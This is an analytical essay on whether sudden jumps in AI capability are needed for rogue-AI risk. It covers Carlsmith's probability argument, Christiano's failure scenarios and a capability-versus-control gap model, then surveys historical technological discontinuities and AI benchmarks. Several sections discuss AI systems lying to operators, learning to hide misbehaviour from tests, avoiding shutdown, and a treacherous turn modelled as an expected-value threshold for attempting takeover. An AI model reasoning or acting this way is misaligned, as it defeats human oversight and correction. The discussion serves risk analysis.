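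The argument has six premises, all about the period before 2070, and Carlsmith gave each a probability that assumes the ones before it are true. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65 percent), and there are strong incentives to do it (80 percent). Building systems that never seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent). Some deployed systems then seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage (65 percent). The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40 percent), and that outcome is an existential catastrophe (95 percent). These probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10 percent.

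None of the premises mentions how quickly AI improves. Carlsmith says that people often assume the danger requires some combination of these five conditions:

1. Fast takeoff: AI goes from a lower level of capability to a much higher and riskier one very rapidly.
2. Discontinuous takeoff: the change is much faster than one would have predicted from the historical trend.
3. Concentrated takeoff: one actor, possibly an AI system, ends up with far more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
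4. Intelligence explosion: feedback from AI to AI research produces explosive growth, at least for a while.
5. Recursive self-improvement: one particular system improves itself, then uses its better abilities to do so again.

He thinks each could make an important difference, but that serious risk can arise without any of them. They can also come apart. A takeoff could be fast while staying on trend, with no actor far ahead and no feedback loop driving it. And a system could improve itself for a while without exploding, because feedback loops can peter out. (Carlsmith uses recursive self-improvement more narrowly than most of this debate, in which the AI doing the research and the AI that results can be different systems.)

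Carlsmith mostly reasons about what happens after the first signs of trouble, which he calls "warning shots". One example is an AI agent that lies to its operators or breaks out of a contained environment while it's still weak enough to stop. He quotes Garfinkel's view that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They presumably wouldn't go on building systems that keep failing in the same horrible way.

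Carlsmith thinks this is too optimistic, partly because a fix can remove the symptom and leave the cause. Penalising a system whenever you catch it lying may teach it not to lie, or only not to tell lies you would catch, and the results would look identical on your tests. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will detect, so warning shots could become rarer even if nobody has solved the underlying problem. Researchers might then conclude that the earlier failures came from a lack of intelligence and that progress had fixed them.

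Some people would also go ahead despite the warnings. Carlsmith imagines very intelligent chimpanzees that can design vaccines and win elections for whoever employs them. Even if everyone knew the chimpanzees might seize power, somebody facing a pandemic or a close senate race would want their help, and those who refused it would fall behind.

Carlsmith's real-world comparison is climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the highest levels of government began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. The problem was still getting worse when he wrote. He admits that the cases differ in many ways, and harm from AI might be much quicker and easier to trace to its source. But climate change is at least a clear example of people having decades of warning and not doing enough.

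The argument doesn't need a single dominant AI either. Chimpanzees are at our mercy even though no one human rules the world. Carlsmith thinks humanity's position would be tenuous, however the takeoff had gone, if nearly all the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and also drove most of the world's scientific and economic growth.

Gradual progress still matters. Carlsmith expects the world to have much better defences by then, including other AI systems that people have made trustworthy. The 40 percent he gives to the fifth premise already implies that people would more likely than not contain the damage. If slower progress halved that figure to 20 percent, the overall estimate would fall from about 5 percent to about 2.6 percent, which is an improvement but still far too high.

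### Does speed matter at all?

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Carlsmith, writing in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It* that takeoff speed doesn't affect the outcome. They think it fairly likely that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence with unprecedented speed, but their conclusion requires only that AI keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. Thresholds make it more urgent to act, because someone who waits until AI is slightly better than humans at everything may have little time left.

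This is a big change of emphasis from 2008, and critics can reasonably ask whether proponents are revising the argument just to save it. Carlsmith mentions several people, including Garfinkel, who have suggested that the case for danger has shifted over the years. He sees some shift, but thinks the basic idea has stayed fairly constant: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and with the wrong objectives they might have reasons to disempower people.

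The claim that speed doesn't matter depends on whether extra time would help enough. If researchers could learn to give AI the right aims in thirty years but not in three, speed would matter a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares are very pessimistic about this kind of research, so they think extra years would make little difference. A less pessimistic reader can accept that the danger doesn't depend on a sudden jump and still think a slow takeoff is much safer than a fast one.

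The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. The paper describes four main ways humanity could survive. Science could hit a barrier, humanity could ban the research, the AI's goals could be harmless, or people could reliably detect and disable systems with harmful goals. Gradual progress might make the last three easier to achieve, but it isn't a way to survive by itself.

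They also argue that AI of roughly human-level intelligence could be an existential threat, so the danger could arise before superintelligence. Oversight also has to keep working over the paper's time frame of a few thousand years. Suppose it has a 0.1 percent chance of failing irrecoverably each year. Over 2,000 years, the chance that it never fails is $0.999^{2000}$, or about 14 percent. The yearly risk in this example is constant, so the total risk becomes high without a sudden jump. If safety keeps improving, though, the yearly chance of failure could fall quickly enough to keep the total risk small.

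### Losing control a little at a time

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two catastrophes that follow from gradual progress. In the first, as Burden and colleagues summarise it, companies and governments increasingly hand important work to AI systems trained on things that are easy to measure. A police system might learn to reduce reported crime. The easiest way to do that is probably to prevent crimes at first, but later it may be easier to discourage people from reporting them. Competition keeps organisations using these systems even though some people object, and there is no particular day on which it becomes too late. People may survive, but the machines' goals end up shaping the future much more than human goals do.

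The second catastrophe starts the same way, but the systems acquire goals unrelated to their training objective, such as avoiding shutdown. They obey as long as disobeying would get them switched off. Then a war, a natural disaster or a large cyberattack causes some automated systems to fail, their failures disrupt others, and people are left with systems too sophisticated to get rid of.

Both count as rogue AI. The second ends abruptly, even though the AI improved smoothly, because the automated systems depend on each other so heavily that one failure can spread, much as one failed power line can black out a region.

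In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) draws this distinction more generally, between "decisive" and "accumulative" risks. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms, including misinformation, loss of privacy and economic instability, which weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor, and to the steady build-up of nuclear weapons.

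This account still has a threshold, but it lies in society's ability to absorb shocks. As a toy model, suppose one shock arrives each year, and the chance that it is larger than size $R$ is $e^{-R}$. If society collapses when a shock exceeds its resilience, then a society with resilience $R$ has a yearly chance of collapse of $e^{-R}$. That chance is about 1 in 22,000 at a resilience of 10, 1 in 150 at 5, and 1 in 7 at 2. Resilience can therefore decline steadily while the risk rises faster and faster, and the collapse still happens in a single year.

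*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose their influence over society without any single transformative advance in AI, or even a final shock. In its scenario, AI replaces human workers and then human decision-makers in the economy, produces more and more of the culture, and becomes something governments depend on to operate. Institutions have looked after people partly because they needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As that need shrinks, institutions could drift away from human interests, even though each step makes sense to whoever takes it.

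These last two scenarios, from Kasirzadeh and from Kulveit and colleagues, support a different conclusion from Christiano's. The AI systems in them can be obedient throughout, so people lose control only passively, if at all. The scenarios show that AI might be dangerous without a sudden jump, but they don't by themselves show that it might go rogue without one.

These scenarios also face a serious objection, which Jedlička (2026) raises in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He points out that the people in them hardly fight back, and that every feedback loop makes things worse. In practice, workers losing their jobs might strike or vote for a ban, and governments might change course after a disaster. Jedlička argues that societies have always shaped the technologies they adopt, so it is unrealistic to extrapolate current trends while assuming public attitudes won't change.

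This gives some support to the critics' premise that gradual change leaves people time to adapt. But Jedlička doesn't predict a smooth adjustment, because people react to what they believe is coming. If customers expect a bank to fail, for example, they may all withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of superintelligence could likewise set off a major social conflict before any superintelligence exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation that a technological threshold is near. So gradual progress in AI could still lead to sudden social change, and it isn't obvious whether that would leave people with more control or less.

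### When capability grows faster than control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 paper, state the general argument with very little mathematics. Let $C_{AI}(t)$ be the consequential capabilities of AI at time $t$, and let $C_{control}(t)$ be the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to monitor, limit and interrupt it. The gap between them is

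$$G(t) = C_{AI}(t) - C_{control}(t).$$

If capability grows faster than control, the gap $G$ between them widens ($dG/dt > 0$), even if both curves are smooth. On this view, the danger depends on that gap, so critics who study only the curve for AI capability are looking at the wrong thing.

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that a widening gap doesn't show that control is inadequate or that AI will ever cross a safety limit. Suppose control is adequate whenever $G$ is below zero, and $G$ starts at −5. If the gap widens by 1 each year, it reaches the limit in five years. But if it widens by 1 in the first year, by a half in the second, by a quarter in the third and so on, it keeps widening forever without getting above −3, so control remains adequate.

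Conversely, a gap that stays constant, or even narrows, may already exceed the limit. Nobody has a common scale for capability and control, so subtracting one from the other helps organise the question but can't yet measure the gap. The paper recommends checking particular safeguards against particular kinds of failure, since a good average could hide one fatal weakness.

It also compares how often important changes to AI systems reach users with how long it takes to assess and respond to them. If new capabilities arrive every six months and a proper response takes two years, three more rounds will arrive before the first response is ready, and a fourth will arrive with it. This needn't be dangerous, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour, or a company may delay releasing the new system.

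The gap argument is therefore sound but modest. It shows that losing control doesn't logically require a sudden jump. Whether people are actually losing control depends on how quickly safeguards improve, which graphs of AI capability don't measure.

### The treacherous turn

In Bostrom's "treacherous turn," an AI with unintended aims behaves well while it is weak, because misbehaving would get it switched off or retrained. It stops cooperating once it is strong enough to succeed. This is the hardest case for separating gradual arguments from sudden ones, because the AI's behavior can change suddenly even if its capability has grown smoothly.

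The logic is easy to write down. Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt to escape control succeeds. Suppose that, measured by the AI's own aims, success is worth $S$, continued obedience is worth $C$, and a failed attempt is worth nothing. An AI that weighs its options this way will make the attempt when $pS > C$, which means when

$$p > \frac{C}{S}.$$

If a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI and obedience is worth 60, the AI obeys until its chance of success passes 60 percent. If that chance starts at 10 percent and rises by five points a year, the AI's operators will see ten years of good behaviour and then a takeover attempt in the eleventh, even though the AI improved no more in that year than in any other.

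This brings back a threshold, but a different one from the threshold critics attack. A smooth change in the AI's chance of success produces a sudden change in its behaviour. That sudden change would also come as a surprise because, unlike Fermi's reactor, an AI planning a treacherous turn has a strong reason to hide how close it is to the threshold.

The threshold depends on people as well as on the AI. Restricting what a system can access lowers its chance of success, and strong rival systems probably do too. So the threshold isn't a fixed level of capability, and the same model might be past it in one setting and far below it in another. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power quite well.

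Gradual progress offers some protection, because weaker systems will make mistakes. Suppose an AI's true chance of success is 20 percent, its estimates of that chance vary around the true figure with a standard deviation of 20 points, and it acts only if its estimate is above 60 percent. Its estimate will be that high, at least two standard deviations above the true figure, about 2.3 percent of the time. Among 1,000 independent systems, about 23 would therefore try too early and probably get caught. In practice, a thousand copies of one model would share many of the same errors, so the number could easily be zero or several hundred.

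Carlsmith gives a reason to expect less help from early mistakes. An AI system may need much the same awareness to understand that power is useful as to understand that getting caught would be bad for it. If AI systems gain both kinds of understanding together, the period of clumsy, visible misbehaviour could be very short or never happen, even if general capability rises gradually. Burden and colleagues similarly note that the ability to deceive might jump without a jump in overall progress. If developers respond to each early attempt by penalising whatever they detected, the systems that remain may be the ones that hide best.

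The calculation also assumes that the AI has stable aims and pursues them fairly coherently over years. Burden and colleagues point out that people, the most generally intelligent beings we know of, often don't behave like this. An AI with muddled or short-lived aims might cause a lot of trouble without ever planning to turn on people.

The treacherous turn is a problem for the critics' argument whether or not it counts as a threshold. If it does, the long record of smooth progress isn't evidence against thresholds, because capability also grows smoothly in this scenario. If it doesn't, people could lose control without crossing a threshold, and the argument's first premise is false.

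### What falls if progress is gradual

In Bostrom's scenario, a single project wins only if its lead is long compared with the takeoff. If the takeoff is smooth but lasts only a year, a project with a six-month lead is halfway through before its nearest rival begins, and that might be enough to win. The critics therefore defeat the classic arguments only if progress is slow as well as smooth, or if several projects stay close together.

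If progress is slow and widely shared, the classic scenarios of 1965, 2008 and 2014 fail as arguments for danger. There would be many ultraintelligent machines, rather than a first one determining the outcome, and people would already have encountered weaker ones. This is an important success for the critics, because these scenarios shaped how most people imagine rogue AI.

More time would weaken Carlsmith's argument but not defeat it, since it improves the odds of correction without guaranteeing it. The same goes for the treacherous turn and Christiano's second scenario, because more exposure to imperfect systems gives people more chances to catch one. Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion is unaffected only if they're right that the extra time wouldn't be enough.

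Christiano's first scenario and the gap argument already assume gradual progress, so evidence of it doesn't count against them. It doesn't count against accumulative risk or gradual disempowerment either, although those are mostly about something other than rogue AI. Slow change may even make these dangers harder to fight, because there is no obvious moment to object. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that a gradual takeoff gives people time to test AI that is slightly below human level and to bring governments on board, but that the outcome then depends on the usual messy political and economic competition, and nobody is in a position to control it.

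The first premise is therefore true of the scenario in which a single machine escapes before anyone has seen a weaker one fail, but not of every way of losing control. How seriously to take that scenario depends on how often technologies advance in sudden jumps.

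## How often technologies in general have jumped

The best-known count of past jumps is AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group worked on until 2020. It includes the steamship *Great Eastern*. The researchers wanted to know how often technologies of any kind have jumped, so they could use that base rate as a starting estimate for AI before considering what might make AI different.

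### How the count worked

AI Impacts (2019) began by asking people for examples of technologies that had jumped, and collected around ninety suggestions through Facebook, Quora, personal contacts and other sources. The researchers then chose specific things to measure and looked for historical data. They ended up with 38 trends (37 by one of their own counts) in about 21 areas of technology, ranging from the height of the tallest structure to the number of Americans dying of syphilis.

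To size a jump, they worked out how long the old rate of progress would have needed to reach the new record, and subtracted the time that had really passed:

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\text{new record} - \text{last record}}{\text{past progress per year}} - \text{years since the last record}.$$

In their example, the last record was 600 units, set five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new machine then reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. If the trend looks exponential, you do the same calculation with logarithms.

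They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and a bigger one large. They also judged by eye whether each jump was "robust", meaning clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the earlier trend. When a trend is noisy and has few data points, some points will often fall far from the best-fit line even if nothing remarkable happened.

Ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust:

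- the Pyramid of Djoser, around 2650 BC
- the *Great Eastern*
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun, which Germany used to shell Paris from 75 miles away in the First World War
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957
- a ceramic superconductor discovered in 1987, which carried electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than any earlier material

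Another 53 events produced smaller or less certain jumps. Only five of those were robust.

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. On average, a trend had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a jump in any given year. Katja Grace, who summed up the results for AI Impacts in 2020, concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common".

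### A cable and a bomb

Before 1858, messages could cross the Atlantic only by ship, which took about nine days at the record speed of 14 knots. That August, operators sent the first telegrams through a seabed cable. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the jump at 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate, measured by the speed of a 140-character message.

You can get close to that figure with rounded numbers. A 98-word message from Queen Victoria took about sixteen and a half hours to transmit, or ten minutes a word. At that rate, 140 characters (about 25 words) would take around four hours. The shortest crossing is roughly 1,600 nautical miles, so the message travelled at about 400 knots. Steamship records rose from 14 knots at the time to 18.6 in 1884, or 0.18 knots a year. At that pace, ships would have matched the telegraph after

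$$\frac{400 - 14}{0.18} \approx 2{,}100 \text{ years}.$$

AI Impacts fitted its trend to earlier crossings, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows that the figure is so large because the telegraph was about thirty times faster than a ship, and ships were improving very slowly.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed after six weeks, and nobody had a working replacement until 1866. While it worked, the jump for short messages was equal to two thousand years of progress at the earlier rate, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship.

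The jump also disappears if you measure something else. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) looked at how much information a line can carry multiplied by how far it can carry it, and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. (A note added in 2023 warns that the page contains uncorrected errors, though AI Impacts thinks the conclusion probably survives them.)

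Nuclear weapons are a more serious case. Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. Over about a thousand years, this number rose from 0.5 to 2. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki scored around 4,500. AI Impacts counts this as a jump of about 7,000 years of progress, assuming that explosives had been improving exponentially. With the rounded numbers here, the rating doubled twice in a thousand years, so the roughly eleven doublings from 2 to 4,500 would take about 5,600 years. Assuming linear improvement instead gives about three million years. The bomb was clearly a jump, but the size of that jump in years depends heavily on the assumed curve.

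Even for nuclear weapons, whether there was a jump depends on the measure. AI Impacts found no clear drop in the cost of a given amount of explosive power, though the evidence is weak. The project that produced the first bombs cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

Grace lists several possible reasons for the suddenness. The bomb drew on a newly discovered energy source far denser than any chemical one. Governments spent huge sums on it as soon as they understood that it was possible. And a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, which creates a threshold. A discussion under the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* adds that uranium and plutonium were very scarce, which limited the usual practice of building small test versions before useful ones.

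### What the jumps had in common

Most of the jumps were in a product's features, such as the size of a ship, rather than in how well the product did its main job.

| What the trend measured | Trends | With any jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A technical feature, such as superconducting temperature | 8 | 4 | 3 |
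| How well a product does its job, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Anything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

These counts include jumps that weren't robust, and six trends is a very small sample. Still, the pattern makes sense. One determined person can build an enormous ship, as the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel did with the *Great Eastern*, but it's much harder to make a ship far better at carrying passengers for profit. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years and ended up laying cables, including the 1866 transatlantic cable. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, against a previous record of about one mile, but it was inaccurate and wore out its barrels. Germany may have had the ability to build one for some time but no reason to.

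If the same pattern holds for AI, a sudden leap in one narrow skill is more likely than a sudden leap in overall ability. This supports the critics' case, since escaping human control would presumably require many skills at once.

Four of the ten large jumps involved crossing the Atlantic, and two of these happened when steady progress reached a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster from 1903 onwards, but their speed didn't count towards the record for the fastest crossing until one could fly far enough to cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' first plane could do about 30 miles an hour, not much different from a fast liner. By 1919, when a plane first had the range to cross, planes were about four times as fast as the best ship, so sixteen years of gradual improvement entered the record in a single day.

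The missile is an even clearer example, because it has no power for most of its flight and so must reach about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. The fastest plane in AI Impacts' record for the crossing flew at 288 knots. Any missile that could cross would therefore break the record by a factor of more than twenty, even if each earlier rocket had been only slightly better than the last. Grace points out that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted this. In both cases step-by-step progress produced the jump, which is a problem for the argument that such progress rules jumps out.

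Jumps also tended to come with a change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress soon afterwards. Fast progress doesn't always follow a jump, though. Egyptian builders went from a pyramid of 62.5 metres to one of 146.5 metres in about a century, but nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

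### Why most technologies don't jump

In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), Paul Christiano argues that technologies rarely jump because, for most things people want to build, a slightly worse version is easier to build and almost as useful. If many people are trying, somebody will therefore finish the worse version first, and the better version will be only a small improvement on it. He says this has "a great historical track record" and names nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He expects it to apply to AGI because a slightly worse AGI would have almost as much impact.

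The explanation assumes that a slightly worse version is still useful and that many people are trying to build a better one. Many of the ten exceptions seem to break at least one of these conditions. For some, a slightly worse version was nearly worthless. Half a critical mass of uranium won't produce a nuclear explosion, and a telegraph cable that stops in the middle of the ocean can't carry messages across it. In other cases, hardly anyone else was trying to build something similar, as with the *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun. So the record supports Christiano quite well for products that companies compete to improve, which describes AI today. It gives less support if some ability is worth little until it is nearly complete.

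*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, explains continuity differently. When thousands of people work on something, they divide it into smaller problems. If all of these have to be solved, the remaining problems still limit overall progress after a breakthrough on one. If progress on one can substitute for progress on another, overall progress is the sum of many contributions, and surprises tend to average out. For example, if overall progress is the average of 100 separate lines of research and one of them advances fifty years overnight, the average advances six months. Researchers also tend to take the easiest gains first, which leaves fewer big ones for later.

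This argument works well for a mature field. It's weaker if a single discovery improves all 100 lines at once, and Shah and colleagues accept that a large enough paradigm change could create a new set of problems with a different rate of progress.

### Problems with the count

AI Impacts searched specifically for jumps, so they are overrepresented in its sample, and its 32 percent can't be taken as the share of all technologies that jump. The group calls the figure a loose upper bound. It may also have missed some jumps, because it often studied only part of a technology's history. For message speed, it skipped the years from 1493 to 1841 because the data had too many gaps.

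Measuring jumps in years of past progress causes a different problem, and for AI it may be the bigger one. When a trend is slow, a modest improvement can equal centuries. When it's fast, even an enormous improvement equals very little. Take training compute, which grows about fivefold a year. If a company trained a model tomorrow with 10,000 times as much compute as any before it, the jump would be

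$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{\ln 5} \approx 5.7 \text{ years},$$

which is too small to count even as moderate. A jump like that would shock everyone in the field. So AI could go on having no large discontinuities in AI Impacts' sense while changing abruptly by any practical standard.

The size of the jump also depends on the curve chosen for the trend, as it did for the Royal Navy's warships. Against a hyperbolic trend, the *Great Eastern*'s jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years.

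### Sempere's fifty technologies

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had jumped. He thought 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the list.

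This approach relies on much looser judgements. *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) counts aviation as a big jump because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them". That may well be true, but it isn't a measurement. Sempere also suspects that someone interested in jumps will see too many of them.

Sempere's 24 percent and AI Impacts' 32 percent measure different things, so neither confirms the other. An AI Impacts researcher explained the difference in a comment on the post. AI Impacts took suggestions of technologies, dropped the unpromising ones, collected data on the rest and checked for large, robust jumps. The 32 percent is the share of promising cases that passed the final checks. Sempere's figure is closer to the share of all technologies that would look promising in the first place.

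AI Impacts had also investigated eight of Sempere's technologies. He thought seven of them had plausibly had big jumps, but AI Impacts had found jumps in only three. They disagreed about the printing press, for example, which Sempere counts as a big jump. AI Impacts found that book prices fell steeply after it, but they had apparently fallen about as steeply not long before, when paper replaced parchment, so the second fall didn't clearly break the trend.

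Sempere adjusts for this by supposing that a third of his big jumps would pass a stricter test. That leaves 4 out of 50, which he rounds up to 10 percent. He also estimates that a technology that does jump has about a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year. Together, these estimates give an ordinary technology about a 1 percent chance of a large, robust jump over ten years. For AI, he raises them to 30 percent and 2 percent a year, which gives about 5.5 percent over ten years. He admits that the increase for AI is mostly intuition, and he made it in 2020, before most of the recent progress in AI.

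### Low base rate or proof of possibility

Shah and colleagues use the AI Impacts study as evidence that large jumps are rare in fields where people are working hard to improve something, and their safety plan relies partly on this. They are more confident than Grace is in her summary, since her own estimate of how common jumps are went up. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because a deliberate search found ten large, clear jumps in thousands of years of history, which makes such a jump unlikely for any particular measure in the next few years.

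Shah and colleagues expect AI to improve smoothly relative to the computing power, data and research effort that go into it, but not necessarily over calendar time. AI Impacts measured jumps in calendar time. If a government suddenly spends a hundred times more on a technology and gets a hundred times more out of it, AI Impacts would see a jump and Shah and colleagues might not. The same goes for a sudden increase in research done by AI.

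People who expect a sudden takeoff can accept the low base rate and still point to exceptions. The 2025 post *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* concedes that highly profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have happened years earlier. It then lists a few that did: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase is a good example because anyone could have made money from the idea for decades. These cases show that competition doesn't always find the obvious improvement, but not that this happens often, and the suitcase is weak evidence about AI.

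The base rate also applies to one measure at a time, so large jumps could be rare on each measure without being rare overall. Another commenter on Sempere's post argued that a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. If there were twenty such abilities, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of a large jump per year, the chance of at least one jump in ten years would be $1 - 0.999^{200}$, or about 18 percent. Real abilities probably rise together, which would lower this figure, and a jump in one ability isn't the same as a loss of control.

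Yudkowsky's point that progress may look gradual only in hindsight applies to this record too. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, supports Christiano's view with a chart of British economic output on which the Industrial Revolution is part of a smooth exponential curve. One of Sempere's commenters distrusts such charts and would rather ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. European ships, for example, grew gradually in Europe, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs.

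Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that such disagreements come from assumptions the data can't settle, such as how far back to look and what shape to expect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees long-run technological progress as exponential, with each technology taking over as the last one levels off. His critic Theodore Modis thinks progress as a whole follows an S-curve, which looks exponential until about halfway and then flattens. The two views predict nearly the same data on the early part of the curve. Fisher and Severini suggest viewing progress as a race between new ideas and new bottlenecks. Growth accelerates if ideas outpace bottlenecks, stagnates if bottlenecks outpace ideas, and stays steady if the two are balanced.

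They are right that past data alone can't show which of these curves a technology will follow, and forecasters on both sides have been wrong. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams, starting from the growth of coal output, predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, but in the United States it is now around 92 percent and still rising.

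## Jumps and steady growth on particular AI tasks

AI has a shorter history than shipping or explosives, but its progress on some tasks is much easier to measure. Of these tasks, chess has the longest good record of progress.

### Chess, photographs and Go

In May 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Newspaper readers who followed it could reasonably conclude that machines had overtaken people at chess that week.

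Chess ratings rose much more steadily. The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs by playing them against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracked the association's top-rated program each year from 1984 to 2018 and found very regular progress, with no jump as large as ten years of progress. The ratings jumped by four years' progress in 2008, when the association moved to faster computers at about the same time as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, reached the top.

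Deep Blue ran on specialised chips, so that list can't show how far it stood from the trend. Its two matches against Kasparov give a rough idea. Chess uses Elo ratings, under which a player rated $d$ points above the opponent should score, on average,

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. Deep Blue had lost a first match in February 1996 by 4–2, although, as Internet Chess Club (2025) recounts, it won the opening game. A third of the points is what you would expect from a player rated 120 points below Kasparov. IBM then upgraded the machine heavily, and it won the rematch 3½–2½, which fits a player rated about 60 points above him. Six games are far too few to measure a rating properly. But on these numbers, a gain of roughly 180 points over fifteen months was enough to turn a clear defeat into a historic victory.

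Chess programs took decades to cross the range of human performance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* dates the first program within that range to 1957 at the latest. The best machine rating on the Swedish list passed the best human rating in 2006, nine years after Deep Blue's win.

Image recognition changed much more abruptly. In the annual ImageNet contest, which began in 2010, researchers wrote programs to label photographs. Each program got five guesses per picture, and the winner's error rate was 28.2 percent in the first year and 25.8 percent in the second. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet had an error rate of 16.4 percent, or 15.3 percent in a version trained on extra pictures. The runner-up's error rate was about 26 percent.

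AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet only three years ahead of the earlier trend. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in a year, so at that rate AlexNet's 9.4-point improvement should have taken 3.9 years, but it took one. This assumes a linear trend in the error rate, which is probably wrong, since cutting the rate from 50 percent to 49 is much easier than cutting it from 2 percent to 1. AlexNet comes out four years ahead if the trend is linear in the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is linear in the reciprocal.

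All three figures are below the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump. But they compare AlexNet with a trend drawn through two data points, so they are weak evidence about how much progress to expect in 2012. AlexNet's larger effect was on how researchers worked, as most of the field then switched to deep neural networks. By 2015 the best programs' error rate had fallen below the 5.1 percent that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* uses as the benchmark for a practised human.

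Go is the most disputed of the older cases. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo won all five formal games against the European champion, Fan Hui. The following March it beat Lee Sedol 4–1. Rémi Coulom, who designed one of the strongest earlier programs, had thought such a victory was about ten years away.

Just before the Lee Sedol match, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that the jump looks smaller once you account for the resources behind it. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. The largest version used 280 graphics chips and 1,920 ordinary processors, while most of its rivals ran on 36 processors or fewer. Extra hardware alone raised its Elo rating from around 2200 to well over 3000. By the formula above, a player with an 800-point lead should win about 99 percent of games. DeepMind also had a team of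 15 to 20 people, compared with one or two working on Go at Facebook.

Constantin (2017), in *Performance Trends in AI*, likewise stresses the additional hardware and data. Uneven hardware complicates any trend line. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* (computer-go.info) warns that its data include both a 2014 event where programs ran on two-core laptops and AlphaGo's match a year later on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips.

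In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated from past progress and predicted superhuman Go in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Progress then slowed, so the same method would probably have given a later date in early 2015. Progress sped up again just before AlphaGo's victory, as other programmers added neural networks to their programs.

Go programs may have improved steadily relative to the hardware, data and effort put into them, but DeepMind increased all three at once, so players saw a sudden jump. A critic can fairly say that the jump has an ordinary explanation, but someone worried about sudden change can reply that a rich company could produce a similar jump in a more dangerous skill.

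Brundage also makes a point that is less favorable to the critics. If the project had waited another ten or twenty years, better hardware could have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman strength in one step. He suspects that the range of human skill is fairly narrow compared with the range of possible skill. The long time AI took to cross the human range in chess and Go seems to count against this, since AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives more than thirty years from beginner to superhuman. But in image recognition the crossing took about three years, starting with AlexNet, the first ImageNet entrant to beat AI Impacts' beginner benchmark, and ending in 2015. These tasks are very different and the definition of a beginner is loose, so three cases can't establish that crossings are getting shorter.

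### ChatGPT

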